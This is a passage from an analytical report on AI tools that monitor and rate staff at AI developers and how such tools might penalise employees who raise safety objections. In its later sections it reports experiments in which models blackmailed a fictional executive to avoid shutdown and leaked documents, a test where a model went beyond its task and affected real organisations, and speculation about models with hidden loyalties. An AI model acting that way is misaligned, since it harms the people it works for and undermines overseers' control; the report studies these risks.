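As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 leak and another 100 have lawfully raised concerns. Its tool flags 90 percent of the leakers. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of those who raised concerns, because their records look similar to leakers' records, and 1 percent of everyone else.

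| Group | Staff | Chance of a flag | Expected flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakers | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 7% |
| Staff who lawfully raised concerns | 100 | 10% | 10 | 16% |
| Everyone else | 4,895 | 1% | 49 | 77% |
| Total | 5,000 | | about 63 | 100% |

About 93 percent of the people flagged leaked nothing. Employees who raised concerns are 2 percent of the staff but 16 percent of those flagged, and they outnumber the flagged leakers by more than two to one.

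The company might not notice the unequal treatment. If the tool flagged people who had raised concerns no more often than anyone else, it would produce about 54 flags instead of 63, and the share of flags that correctly identified leakers would rise only from 7 to 8 percent. A security team that checked only how often its flags were right would see almost no difference. To find the problem, it would have to compare the two groups' flag rates, which requires knowing who has raised concerns.

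Leakers are so rare that even a tool with a low false-alarm rate will flag far more innocent people than leakers, and published tests can hide this. Alghamdi and colleagues tested their detector on a sample in which 46 percent of the stretches of activity were malicious, and they warn that their precision (the share of flags that are correct) does not reflect how rare such activity normally is. If a tool caught 90 percent of leakers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, about 99 percent of its flags would be correct in a group where half the people were leakers, but only about 8 percent would be correct in a staff of 5,000 with 5 leakers.

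A false-alarm rate of 1 percent may also be optimistic. In Flynt's simulation, eight of the ten models wrongly escalated about 2 percent of innocent employees during a quiet period, and Llama 3.3 70B escalated 81 percent. But 2 percent was one person out of 48, and 48 people are too few to tell a rate of 1 percent from one of 4 percent. The simulation had no group of innocent employees who had raised objections, so it doesn't support the 10 percent figure either. A company would have to measure that rate on its own staff.

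### From a flag to a rating

A flag by itself is only a reason for someone to look. The process that follows at OpenAI or Anthropic is not public, and apart from hints in a few documents, any account of it is inference. OpenAI's senior investigator works with the personnel, legal and IT departments, according to Huxiu, and Anthropic has a role that involves conducting sensitive interviews. Both companies' privacy policies let them examine employees' data during an investigation.

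Suppose the tool flags the researcher in April, after she opens dozens of restricted files. An investigator suspends her access to unreleased models and their code while reading her messages, a sensible precaution if she might be stealing a model. After five weeks, the investigator clears her. At her colleagues' pace of about three code changes a week, she would finish the quarter with about 25 instead of 40, even if she had spent no time on safety tests. Her December summary could then include her low output without mentioning that the company had suspended her access.

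The inquiry can also affect her career in other ways. A manager who hears about it may keep her off the next release as a precaution. A tool that drafts reviews might find a message about "the security matter" but miss the later one that closed it. Keeping security records out of personnel files would prevent this last problem, but she would still have lost the five weeks.

Investigators may also find breaches they were not looking for. Suppose a search of anyone's messages has a one-in-five chance of turning up a minor breach of policy, such as a work file sent to a private account. If the company searches everyone the tool in the example flags, it would find breaches by 2 percent of the staff who raised concerns and 0.2 percent of everyone else. The first group would be ten times as likely to face discipline, although both groups break the rules equally often. Each employee's file would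 still look fair on its own, because every finding would be true.

An investigation can also go wrong when evidence of innocence is readily available. An access log identifies an account, but it can take some thought to establish who was using it. In Flynt's simulation, Jax telephoned a colleague, Chris, and then logged in to Chris's account. Chris had been working normally that day on his usual devices. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still classed Chris as a suspect, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 recognised from his normal activity that he was the victim.

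### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons similar to those it gave for dismissing Aschenbrenner. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

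The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied this in an open letter on October 8. OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had helped investigate how OpenAI's own AI agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that they have also accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

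OpenAI has not said publicly how it identified the three, and nothing published links them to the ChatGPT tool. The case is therefore an alleged penalty for safety dissent in which AI has no known role. A tracing tool could settle little of the dispute. Access logs might establish that a document went to an outside group, but the two sides also seem to disagree about what safety staff could normally share. As in Aschenbrenner's case, resolving that depends on how OpenAI treated colleagues who shared similar material.

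### Whether monitoring keeps people quiet

The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had left former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been integral to the job, and they warned of a "chilling" effect (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). The researchers are parties to the dispute and gave no figures, but they know the people concerned. OpenAI's answer does not refute their claim, because even if it dismissed them purely for mishandling information, colleagues who are unsure what counts as mishandling may decide to say less.

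This testimony is the main public evidence that monitoring and leak investigations deter people at AI developers from speaking up. No public data show whether OpenAI's staff raised fewer concerns after The Information described the tool in February 2026, or after the dismissals. OpenAI could compare the number of reports to its anonymous hotline before and after each date, but the hacking incident may have prompted extra reports in the same months, hiding a drop. Asking staff whether they would still report a fault is easier, but they may not do what they say they would.

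A tool that traces leaks starting from news articles threatens people who talk to journalists more than people who complain internally, so it might push some concerns into internal channels, which is what the company wants. This helps only if someone acts on those concerns. If staff at AI developers care more about whether anyone acts on their concerns than about being punished, as federal employees said they did, monitoring may silence fewer people than its critics fear.

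Employees who are still willing to object may do so differently. A researcher who believes that software reads her Slack messages might raise a fault over lunch instead of in a thread. That would keep her out of the software's results but leave her without a dated record of the objection.

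## Deliberate penalties, by managers or by the model

A manager who wants to hurt an objector can use the same scores and security flags that can also hurt her by accident. Experiments suggest that people ask for more dishonesty when they leave the details to a machine, and that machines carry out dishonest orders more readily than people do. There is less evidence that a model might penalise an objector for reasons of its own. In 2025 Anthropic found that models would act against fictional employees who obstructed them, but nobody has shown a model deliberately slanting a real employee's review.

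### How a manager could steer the tool

Suppose the researcher's manager resents her memo and wants to give her a low rating that will look fair to anyone who checks. Asking the tool only for her weaknesses, or switching to a measure on which she does badly, could leave evidence in the prompts or settings. The manager would be less likely to be caught if they set only a goal, such as ranking the team by how much each person helped the launch. The researcher argued for delaying the launch, so she would probably come last, and that would be a reasonable answer to the question.

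A vaguer request is weaker evidence of intent. A goal that doesn't mention her looks like ordinary management, and the manager may sincerely believe it is.

A manager can also get a bad result for an employee without writing an improper prompt, by running the tool repeatedly and keeping the worst draft. Suppose the tool's output varies slightly between runs, and it gives the employee the lower of two grades in one run out of five. If the runs are independent, a manager who tries five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting at least one low grade. Each prompt would look innocent, so a reviewer could detect this only with a log of all five runs.

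### Experiments on delegated cheating

In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which people handed a task to a machine and could gain by cheating. Some people directly specified what the machine should do, while others gave it a high-level goal or training examples. People requested more dishonesty when they could use goals or examples, according to the summary in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a paper on how AI affects cooperation. Petrova (2025), in *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, describes the increase in cheating as potentially dramatic.

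Köbis and colleagues also found that machines were often more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, an announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

Both findings are relevant to the researcher's review. A manager who would never tell a colleague to mark her down for the memo might still ask a tool to rank team members by how much they helped with the launch. In an earlier paper (2021), Köbis and colleagues argued that AI lets people benefit from unethical behaviour while keeping their distance from it.

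The difference in compliance matters because a manager building a case against someone has usually needed other people's help. A personnel officer has to write up the case, and colleagues have to supply the bad feedback. Any of them could refuse, ask why, or testify about it later. A tool that drafts the whole case removes some of these people from the process. The tool may leave a written record, but if the manager gave it only a vague goal, that record will reveal much less than a personnel officer's memory of a conversation with the manager.

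The experiments measured dishonesty, however, not retaliation. Unlike someone who cheats in an experiment, a real manager has to work with the victim afterwards. This might make the manager more reluctant, though an angry one might be less so. The models have also changed since the study, and newer ones may refuse more often.

A model's refusals may do little to protect an objector. The model can easily recognise a fully dishonest instruction, but a hostile manager seldom needs to lie. The researcher did argue with the launch team, and she did produce less code in the spring. A model that would refuse to invent a complaint about her has no obvious reason to refuse to list the real ones.

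### Whole Foods' map of union risk

A company can also use data to look for likely objectors before they act. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, was using a tool to score each of its 510 stores on the risk that staff would unionise. Business Insider had seen internal documents and spoken to at least five people who knew about the tool, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*.

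The score combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, "loyalty", racial diversity and calls to a human resources tip line. Gizmodo Australia also lists violations recorded by the US workplace safety regulator, and the Daily Dot lists distance from the nearest union office, local poverty and unemployment, and employees' allegations of labour-law violations. Stores at risk appeared as red dots on a map.

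Several of these measures count complaints, or problems that lead to complaints. An employee who reported a blocked fire exit on the tip line that the company provided for such calls could therefore have raised her store's union-risk score, even if she had no interest in a union.

According to company text quoted by the Daily Dot, Whole Foods intended the map to direct resources to the stores with the greatest need and to help it deal with problems early. "Resources" could mean a better store manager and a repaired fire exit, or a campaign to talk staff out of a union. The press accounts do not establish which Whole Foods sent, or whether any employee suffered because of a score.

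The scores also covered stores, not individuals, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the map used machine learning. The case is good evidence that a large employer thought collective action worth predicting and treated complaints as a warning sign, but it is not evidence that the employer punished anyone.

Scoring groups would protect individuals less at an AI developer than at a grocery store. A store has too many employees for its score to identify any of them, but a safety team might have six people. If a company scored its teams on how likely they were to sign an open letter, a high score for that team would draw attention to one or two of them. There is no public evidence that any AI developer does this.

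### How likely managers are to do it

Nobody has measured how often managers use AI tools to retaliate against employees who raise objections. But a substantial share of US employees who report wrongdoing say they faced retaliation, and Meta already offers a chatbot that drafts performance reviews. As such tools spread, it is very likely that at least one manager at an AI developer will use one against an objector.

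How much difference the tool would make is less clear, because a hostile manager can write a bad review without it. AI makes the review quicker to write and makes it look neutral. If the results of the delegation experiments hold in offices, some managers who would not have written such a review themselves may also be willing to have AI write it. But the staff of AI developers are unusually well placed to catch these managers. A researcher with access to the same tool can ask it to summarise her own year and compare the summary with her manager's review, though the tool may have had different documents when her manager used it.

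### Models that acted against fictional employees

In the cases so far, the person instructing the model intended the harm. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models took harmful actions without being told to. Anthropic gave the models an ordinary business goal and access to a fictional company's email, then put an obstacle in their way. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the email that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In other scenarios, some leaked confidential documents to a rival. Anthropic called this behavior agentic misalignment.

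Models from every major provider in the experiments showed at least some willingness to do such things, according to an account of the experiments reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) as reading material for a study of how wording affects people's views of AI. According to the same account, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

The conditions were highly artificial. Anthropic invented the company and its staff, placed the compromising message where the model would read it, and left the model few harmless ways to protect its goal. A real inbox contains thousands of routine messages, and a real agent could usually raise the problem with someone. The experiments show that models can act against an employee, but not how often they would do so in a real workplace.

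A cold review would take less initiative than blackmail, since the manager has already asked the model for its opinion of the researcher. It would also be harder to detect, because a slightly ungenerous paragraph looks like any other. But the threat to the model would be much weaker. The executive was about to switch it off that day, whereas the researcher wrote a memo months ago asking for a delay. The model would have to recognise that the memo concerned its own release, and then mark her down for it without being told to.

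The account of Anthropic's blackmail experiments raises the possibility that a model might act preventively, over a longer period, against a person or group who posed no immediate threat. A string of lukewarm reviews that kept safety researchers out of senior posts would be an example. The experiments did not test for this kind of behavior.

A model could treat an objector as an obstacle even if it didn't care about its own survival. Suppose a company gives an agent the goal of keeping a launch on schedule and also lets it suggest who should work on what. The agent could serve that goal by suggesting that the researcher be moved off release testing, even if nobody at the company intended this. If a manager chose the goal because it would have this effect, however, the case is an example of the delegated cheating described above.

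### Harm to real people during tests

Tests in 2026 suggested that such behaviour can also happen outside fiction. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off.

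Anthropic had already reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing, after an outside evaluator's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access.

People have disagreed about what these incidents reveal. Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among several criticisms by Nathan Calvin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

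The second fault is more relevant to staff decisions. It resembles the behaviour of the scheduling agent that moves the researcher aside because she is in the way. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a model would hold a person's objections against them. The people affected had not criticised the model or tried to delay its release, and the task was to retrieve data, not to judge anybody's work.

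### Hidden loyalties

A model might also penalise objectors because someone had secretly trained it to. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a much larger version of this danger, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize power. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

The argument in *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that leaders need other people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their work would remove this check. Leaders might openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, or someone might give AI systems a hidden loyalty that others would struggle to detect. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves, so that nobody else could use them to resist.

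Safety researchers at an AI developer can refuse to sign off a test report, and they may be the ones who discover that a model has a hidden loyalty. If AI can do their jobs, leaders no longer have to persuade them. While leaders still need human staff, a model with a hidden loyalty could help leaders less visibly by writing unfavorable reviews of the researchers most likely to discover it, or by recommending that those researchers lose access to unreleased models. This application to staff reviews is an inference, and there are no known cases.

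There are good reasons to think managers are unlikely, for now, to tamper with a model to penalize staff. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Training a hidden loyalty into a model would also probably require help or silence from some of the staff who might object. A chief executive who only wants to be rid of one researcher can dismiss her, so tampering with a model to do it would be a strange risk to take.

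Staff may be losing their ability to act as a check, though. Another item on Calvin's list is that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Amodei regards this as ordinary business. If the figure is roughly right, people still lead about three-quarters of the tasks, so the company would still slow down if enough of them refused. But each further task that passes to AI makes it easier for the company to do without any one objector.

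### METR's judgement of the risk from models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, is low. In less than a page, it also argues that deliberately engineered misalignment, which seems to include hidden loyalties, poses a low risk.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's case on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.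 Based partly on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

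METR's judgement is only mildly reassuring about staff reviews, because it concerns catastrophes. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of the report, notes that the report's other two threat models are automated research and chemical and biological weapons. A model that is too limited to cause a catastrophe may still be capable of writing a slightly unfair paragraph in a review. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic would notice misalignment therefore apply to reviews, but its main reason for thinking the risk low does not.

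Anthropic's report separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. A bias against people who want to delay a model would be context-dependent, since it would appear only when the AI was writing about those people. The report calls unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Anthropic also uses automated monitoring of its models inside the company, but a monitor designed to detect sabotage might not flag a biased review in which every statement is true.

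On present evidence, a model is much less likely to penalise objectors on its own than a manager is to use one to do so. The experiments and incidents show that a model could do this on its own, but none of them supports even a rough estimate of how often it would happen. If it did happen, it could affect many more people, because a vindictive manager can harm only one team, while a company may use the same model to draft reviews for every team.

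## Whether human review corrects a bad score

When critics worry that a tool scores staff unfairly, companies often answer that a person makes the decision. Meta gave this answer in court about its 2026 layoffs, and California's SB 947 requires a form of human review. Review corrects some errors. Recruiters at a Danish job site who went through a shortlist that favoured men made it noticeably fairer. But in a large American experiment, people with four minutes to compare CVs mostly reproduced the bias in an AI's recommendations. A reviewer is probably most likely to catch a bad score if they read the original work, talk to the employee and can change the score easily.

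### How a reviewer can miss the error

Suppose a tool proposes a rating of 2 out of 5 for the researcher with the memo, because it counted 22 code changes when her colleagues made 40. Her manager wants to get the rating right, and might have given her a 4 after reading her work on their own. But if the manager sees the 2 first, they are more likely to ask whether a 2 is defensible, and her low output in the spring makes it seem so.

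Psychologists call this anchoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which participants decided pretrial cases with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared people who saw an AI's recommendations with people whose tool helped them examine hypotheses. The two groups performed equally well overall, but those who saw recommendations became more willing to say yes on weak evidence than the other group. A company that checks only accuracy can miss this effect.

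A manager cannot find a memo that the tool left out by reading the draft carefully. To learn why the employee's output fell, the manager would have to open the spring's test reports or ask her, and a manager with three hours to review twelve drafts has only fifteen minutes for each.

The review form can also discourage corrections. If managers must give a written reason only when they change the proposed rating, accepting the 2 takes one click, while raising it takes a paragraph and perhaps a conversation with the personnel department. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. People who thought well of AI also corrected fewer, so managers who build AI may be less likely than others to correct a bad score.

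### An experiment with biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct a racially biased hiring tool. The analysis covers 528 participants and 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and Wilson and colleagues discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him. Every remaining selection therefore had either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or the reverse.

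The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the bias. Without recommendations, participants choosing candidates for well-paid jobs favoured the white candidates 49 percent of the time. The figure rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only the non-white candidates. Participants followed milder bias even more closely, favouring white candidates 75 percent of the time when the AI did so about 74 percent of the time.

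Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor moved towards them in some conditions. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. A manager's sincere belief that they ignored a score is therefore weak evidence that the score did not affect them.

However, the four qualified candidates were about equally good by design, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. They were also paid online volunteers who would never meet the people they chose. A manager who knows that the researcher found a serious fault has a good reason to reject the score of 2, and may have to work with her afterwards. The experiment is most relevant to close calls, such as an employee on the boundary between two grades, where the manager has no strong opinion and follows the tool.

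### Reviewers who did better

Professional recruiters corrected more of the bias in a study of real vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's software suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy, and its recruiters can check the list or skip it and search the database themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each method, it divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

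| Method of choosing candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, with no human check | 0.70 |
| Recruiters picking from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without using the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters using the list and then searching | 0.85 |

Checking the list removed just under a third of the gap between women and men. Recruiters who then searched for more candidates narrowed it further, and the combination was fairer than human searching alone.

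These recruiters had advantages that the participants in the American experiment lacked. They could search more than 180,000 CVs for people the AI had missed, and viewed an average of about 106 CVs per vacancy. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The candidates whom recruiters examined most closely were the most evenly balanced, which suggests that effort mattered. But recruiters decided when to use the list, so the vacancies in each group may have differed. The ratios also compare candidates with everyone in the database, without allowing for differences in qualifications.

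Other research also suggests that people check an AI more carefully when the task is part of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's output, and four without it. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks from their own work. When other studies of such experts did find the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the stronger results came from online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly.

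A manager rating their own team is closer to those experts than to the online workers, although someone who leads a product launch may not be an expert on safety tests. Better tools could also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but, with higher-quality AI, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Managers might thus stop checking a tool that is right about nearly everyone, and its remaining errors could fall mostly on people with unusual years, such as a researcher who spent six weeks on safety tests.

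### What a court accepted as human involvement

A Dutch court examined whether people had really reviewed Uber's decisions to shut four drivers out of its app after accusing them of fraud. Software had flagged the drivers, and Uber said that two members of a specialist team had then investigated each case. It mattered how much the team had done because European data protection law restricts decisions that seriously affect a person if software makes them alone.

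A lower court accepted Uber's account in 2021. Uber welcomed its finding of "meaningful human involvement", according to Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the court held Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The review team worked in Kraków, Poland, and the drivers had received only vague messages about what they had done wrong.

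The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court thought the interview made it plausible that a person had really intervened. In the other three cases, Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the drivers for their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account.

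An interview could help the researcher too. If her manager asked why she made so few code changes in the spring, she could quickly explain the six weeks of tests. An interview would not guarantee a fair result, since the manager could listen and still leave the rating at 2. In the fourth driver's case, the court found only that a person had been involved, not that the driver had committed fraud.

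In one of two other rulings that day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" to allocate work and fares, TaxiPoint reported. At an AI developer, a similar score could affect who gets which project months before an annual review. If a manager then checked only the final rating, nobody would have checked the project assignment that contributed to it.

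Both companies argued that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets, but the court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything. The drivers did not immediately get everything they had won. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a €584,000 penalty against Uber in October 2023 for not complying.

The court also limited the right to an explanation in these rulings to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally takes the decision, and that people need an explanation then too. Under the court's reading, an employer whose managers actually review scores may owe staff less information about those scores, even if the managers nearly always agree with the software.

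In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automatic deactivations, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The authority found that no human had intervened in certain deactivations for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. VinciWorks reports that the fine covers 2018 to 2022 and that Uber disputes it and plans to appeal.

### What managers and call-centre workers report

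OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Sixty percent said that algorithmic management improved their decisions, crediting better information, faster decisions and more autonomy. But among managers whose firms used such tools, 28 percent complained of unclear accountability and 27 percent could not follow the software's logic.

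A manager who cannot follow a score's logic will have trouble correcting it. The 27 percent figure may understate the problem, because managers can wrongly believe they understand a score. The 60 percent figure is also weak evidence of better decisions, since the survey asked managers to rate their own decisions and did not check those ratings against any independent measure.

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight British call centres. Of the respondents in telecoms and finance, 81.3 percent faced constant voice recording, which typically includes software that analyses each call's sentiment. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software can score all of them. According to the union representatives, these scores can affect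 variable pay by up to 40 percent.

Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Some call centres let workers ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while others made this difficult. Many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of the scoring. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it.

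This does not show that the corrected scores were more accurate. Call centres that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways, and workers may feel better about being able to challenge a score even if challenges rarely change anything. But a right to challenge a score has an advantage over a manager's routine check, because the worker knows what happened on the call. The researcher likewise knows about her six weeks of tests and has more reason than anyone to bring them up.

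### When a consistent tool could restrain a manager

If the score is fair and the manager is vindictive, the pressure to follow a recommendation could protect an objector. Suppose the tool proposes a 4 for the researcher, citing her test results, and her manager wants to give her a 2. Without the tool, the manager could simply write a bad review, but now they have to explain to someone why they disagree with a record based on the same standards as everyone else's.

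There is some evidence that AI can improve human judgements of people. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. The Danish recruiters produced their fairest lists when they started from the AI's suggestions. In the OECD survey, managers in the United States commonly said that the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

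None of this research involved a manager with a grudge. People who follow a recommendation because they are busy or unsure may behave differently from someone who has already decided to punish an employee. A score's influence can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their earlier practice.

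A rule that managers must justify only their departures from a score would help the researcher if the tool proposes a fair 4, and hurt her if it proposes an unfair 2. Its effect depends on how often each happens. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 employees have raised safety objections, and 15 of them have managers who would mark them down for it. The tool and the rule stop 10 of these managers, so 5 employees are still marked down. But the tool doesn't count safety work, and it wrongly lowers the scores of another 30. If reviewers correct half of those errors, 15 remain and 20 employees are harmed in total, compared with 15 if there were no tool. If reviewers correct four-fifths, 6 remain and the total is 11.

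An AI tool is therefore likely to protect objectors only under fairly demanding conditions:

- The score gives credit for safety work. Otherwise the tool will penalise objectors consistently, whoever their manager is.
- The manager cannot choose the instructions, the documents or the best of several drafts, and the same settings apply to the whole team.
- Someone outside the manager's chain of command reads the reasons for any lowered rating, and can reverse it.
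- The employee can see the score and the records behind it, and can challenge both before the rating affects her pay.

A hostile manager could still get around all of these by taking the researcher off release testing in June, so that her record really is weak by December. A reviewer would discover the cause only by asking who changed her assignment and why.

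## Which safety complaints the law protects

Most American whistleblower law protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law. The researcher with the memo is concerned about a model that could help make a biological weapon, but as far as she knows, releasing it is legal. If she works on safety in California, a state law in force since January 2026 probably protects her anyway. A colleague outside the safety team who reported the same test result might have no protection. A bill in Congress would cover them both, but it is not known to have become law as of December 2026.

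Whether or not an AI tool plays a part in the decision, treating someone badly because of a complaint is illegal retaliation only if the complaint was a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law forbids an employer to punish. If the memo was not protected, her manager could in most cases openly mark her down for it.

### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects workers in the state who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation to the government or inside the company. LawAI considered it the most important existing protection for staff of AI developers. Its main gap is that it does not apply to a case like the researcher's unless the release broke a law or regulation.

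California's newer AI laws have narrowed the gap. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose the company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that helps with biological weapons, and the company released this model without them. The researcher could then report a violation of SB 53, and section 1102.5 should protect her whatever her job is. No court is known to have tested this combination of laws. She would be wise to read the framework before writing her memo and cite the passage that promises the safeguards.

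A few other states protect reports of danger even if no law was broken. Illinois covers any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York's protection also extends beyond violations of law, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Elsewhere an employee may have to rely on judge-made law, which typically forbids dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy and so may not cover a middling performance rating. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether this law will apply.

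### SB 53

SB 53 also has its own whistleblower rules, which apply even if no law has been broken. They cover employees involved in risk assessment, safety management or incident response, according to the National Law Review. These employees can report a danger to the public if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

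The incident must also be of a kind the law lists. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the list, which includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, certain conduct without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. An employee who sues can ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and can recover legal fees after winning.

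The researcher's test result fits these rules well. Biological weapons are on the list, an attack could easily hurt more than 50 people, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But she could lose her protection if the result involved conventional explosives instead. LawAI objected that an earlier draft would probably not cover an employee who found a model giving expert help with conventional explosives, and the final list still leaves them out.

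The threshold can also exclude a serious warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, causing no known deaths. An employee who had predicted the break-in would have needed reason to expect something much worse to qualify under the danger rule.

SB 53's limit on which jobs it covers is probably the larger gap. An engineer on the launch team might read the researcher's report and conclude that the company is understating the danger. If his job doesn't include assessing or managing such risks, SB 53 doesn't protect him, and he has to rely on laws that protect only reports of lawbreaking.

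### Securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have long been listed, and Anthropic's staff should have come under the Act by the time its shares began trading in November 2026. A dangerous test result could become evidence of fraud if the company had told investors that its tests found no serious weapons risk, but the result is not fraud by itself.

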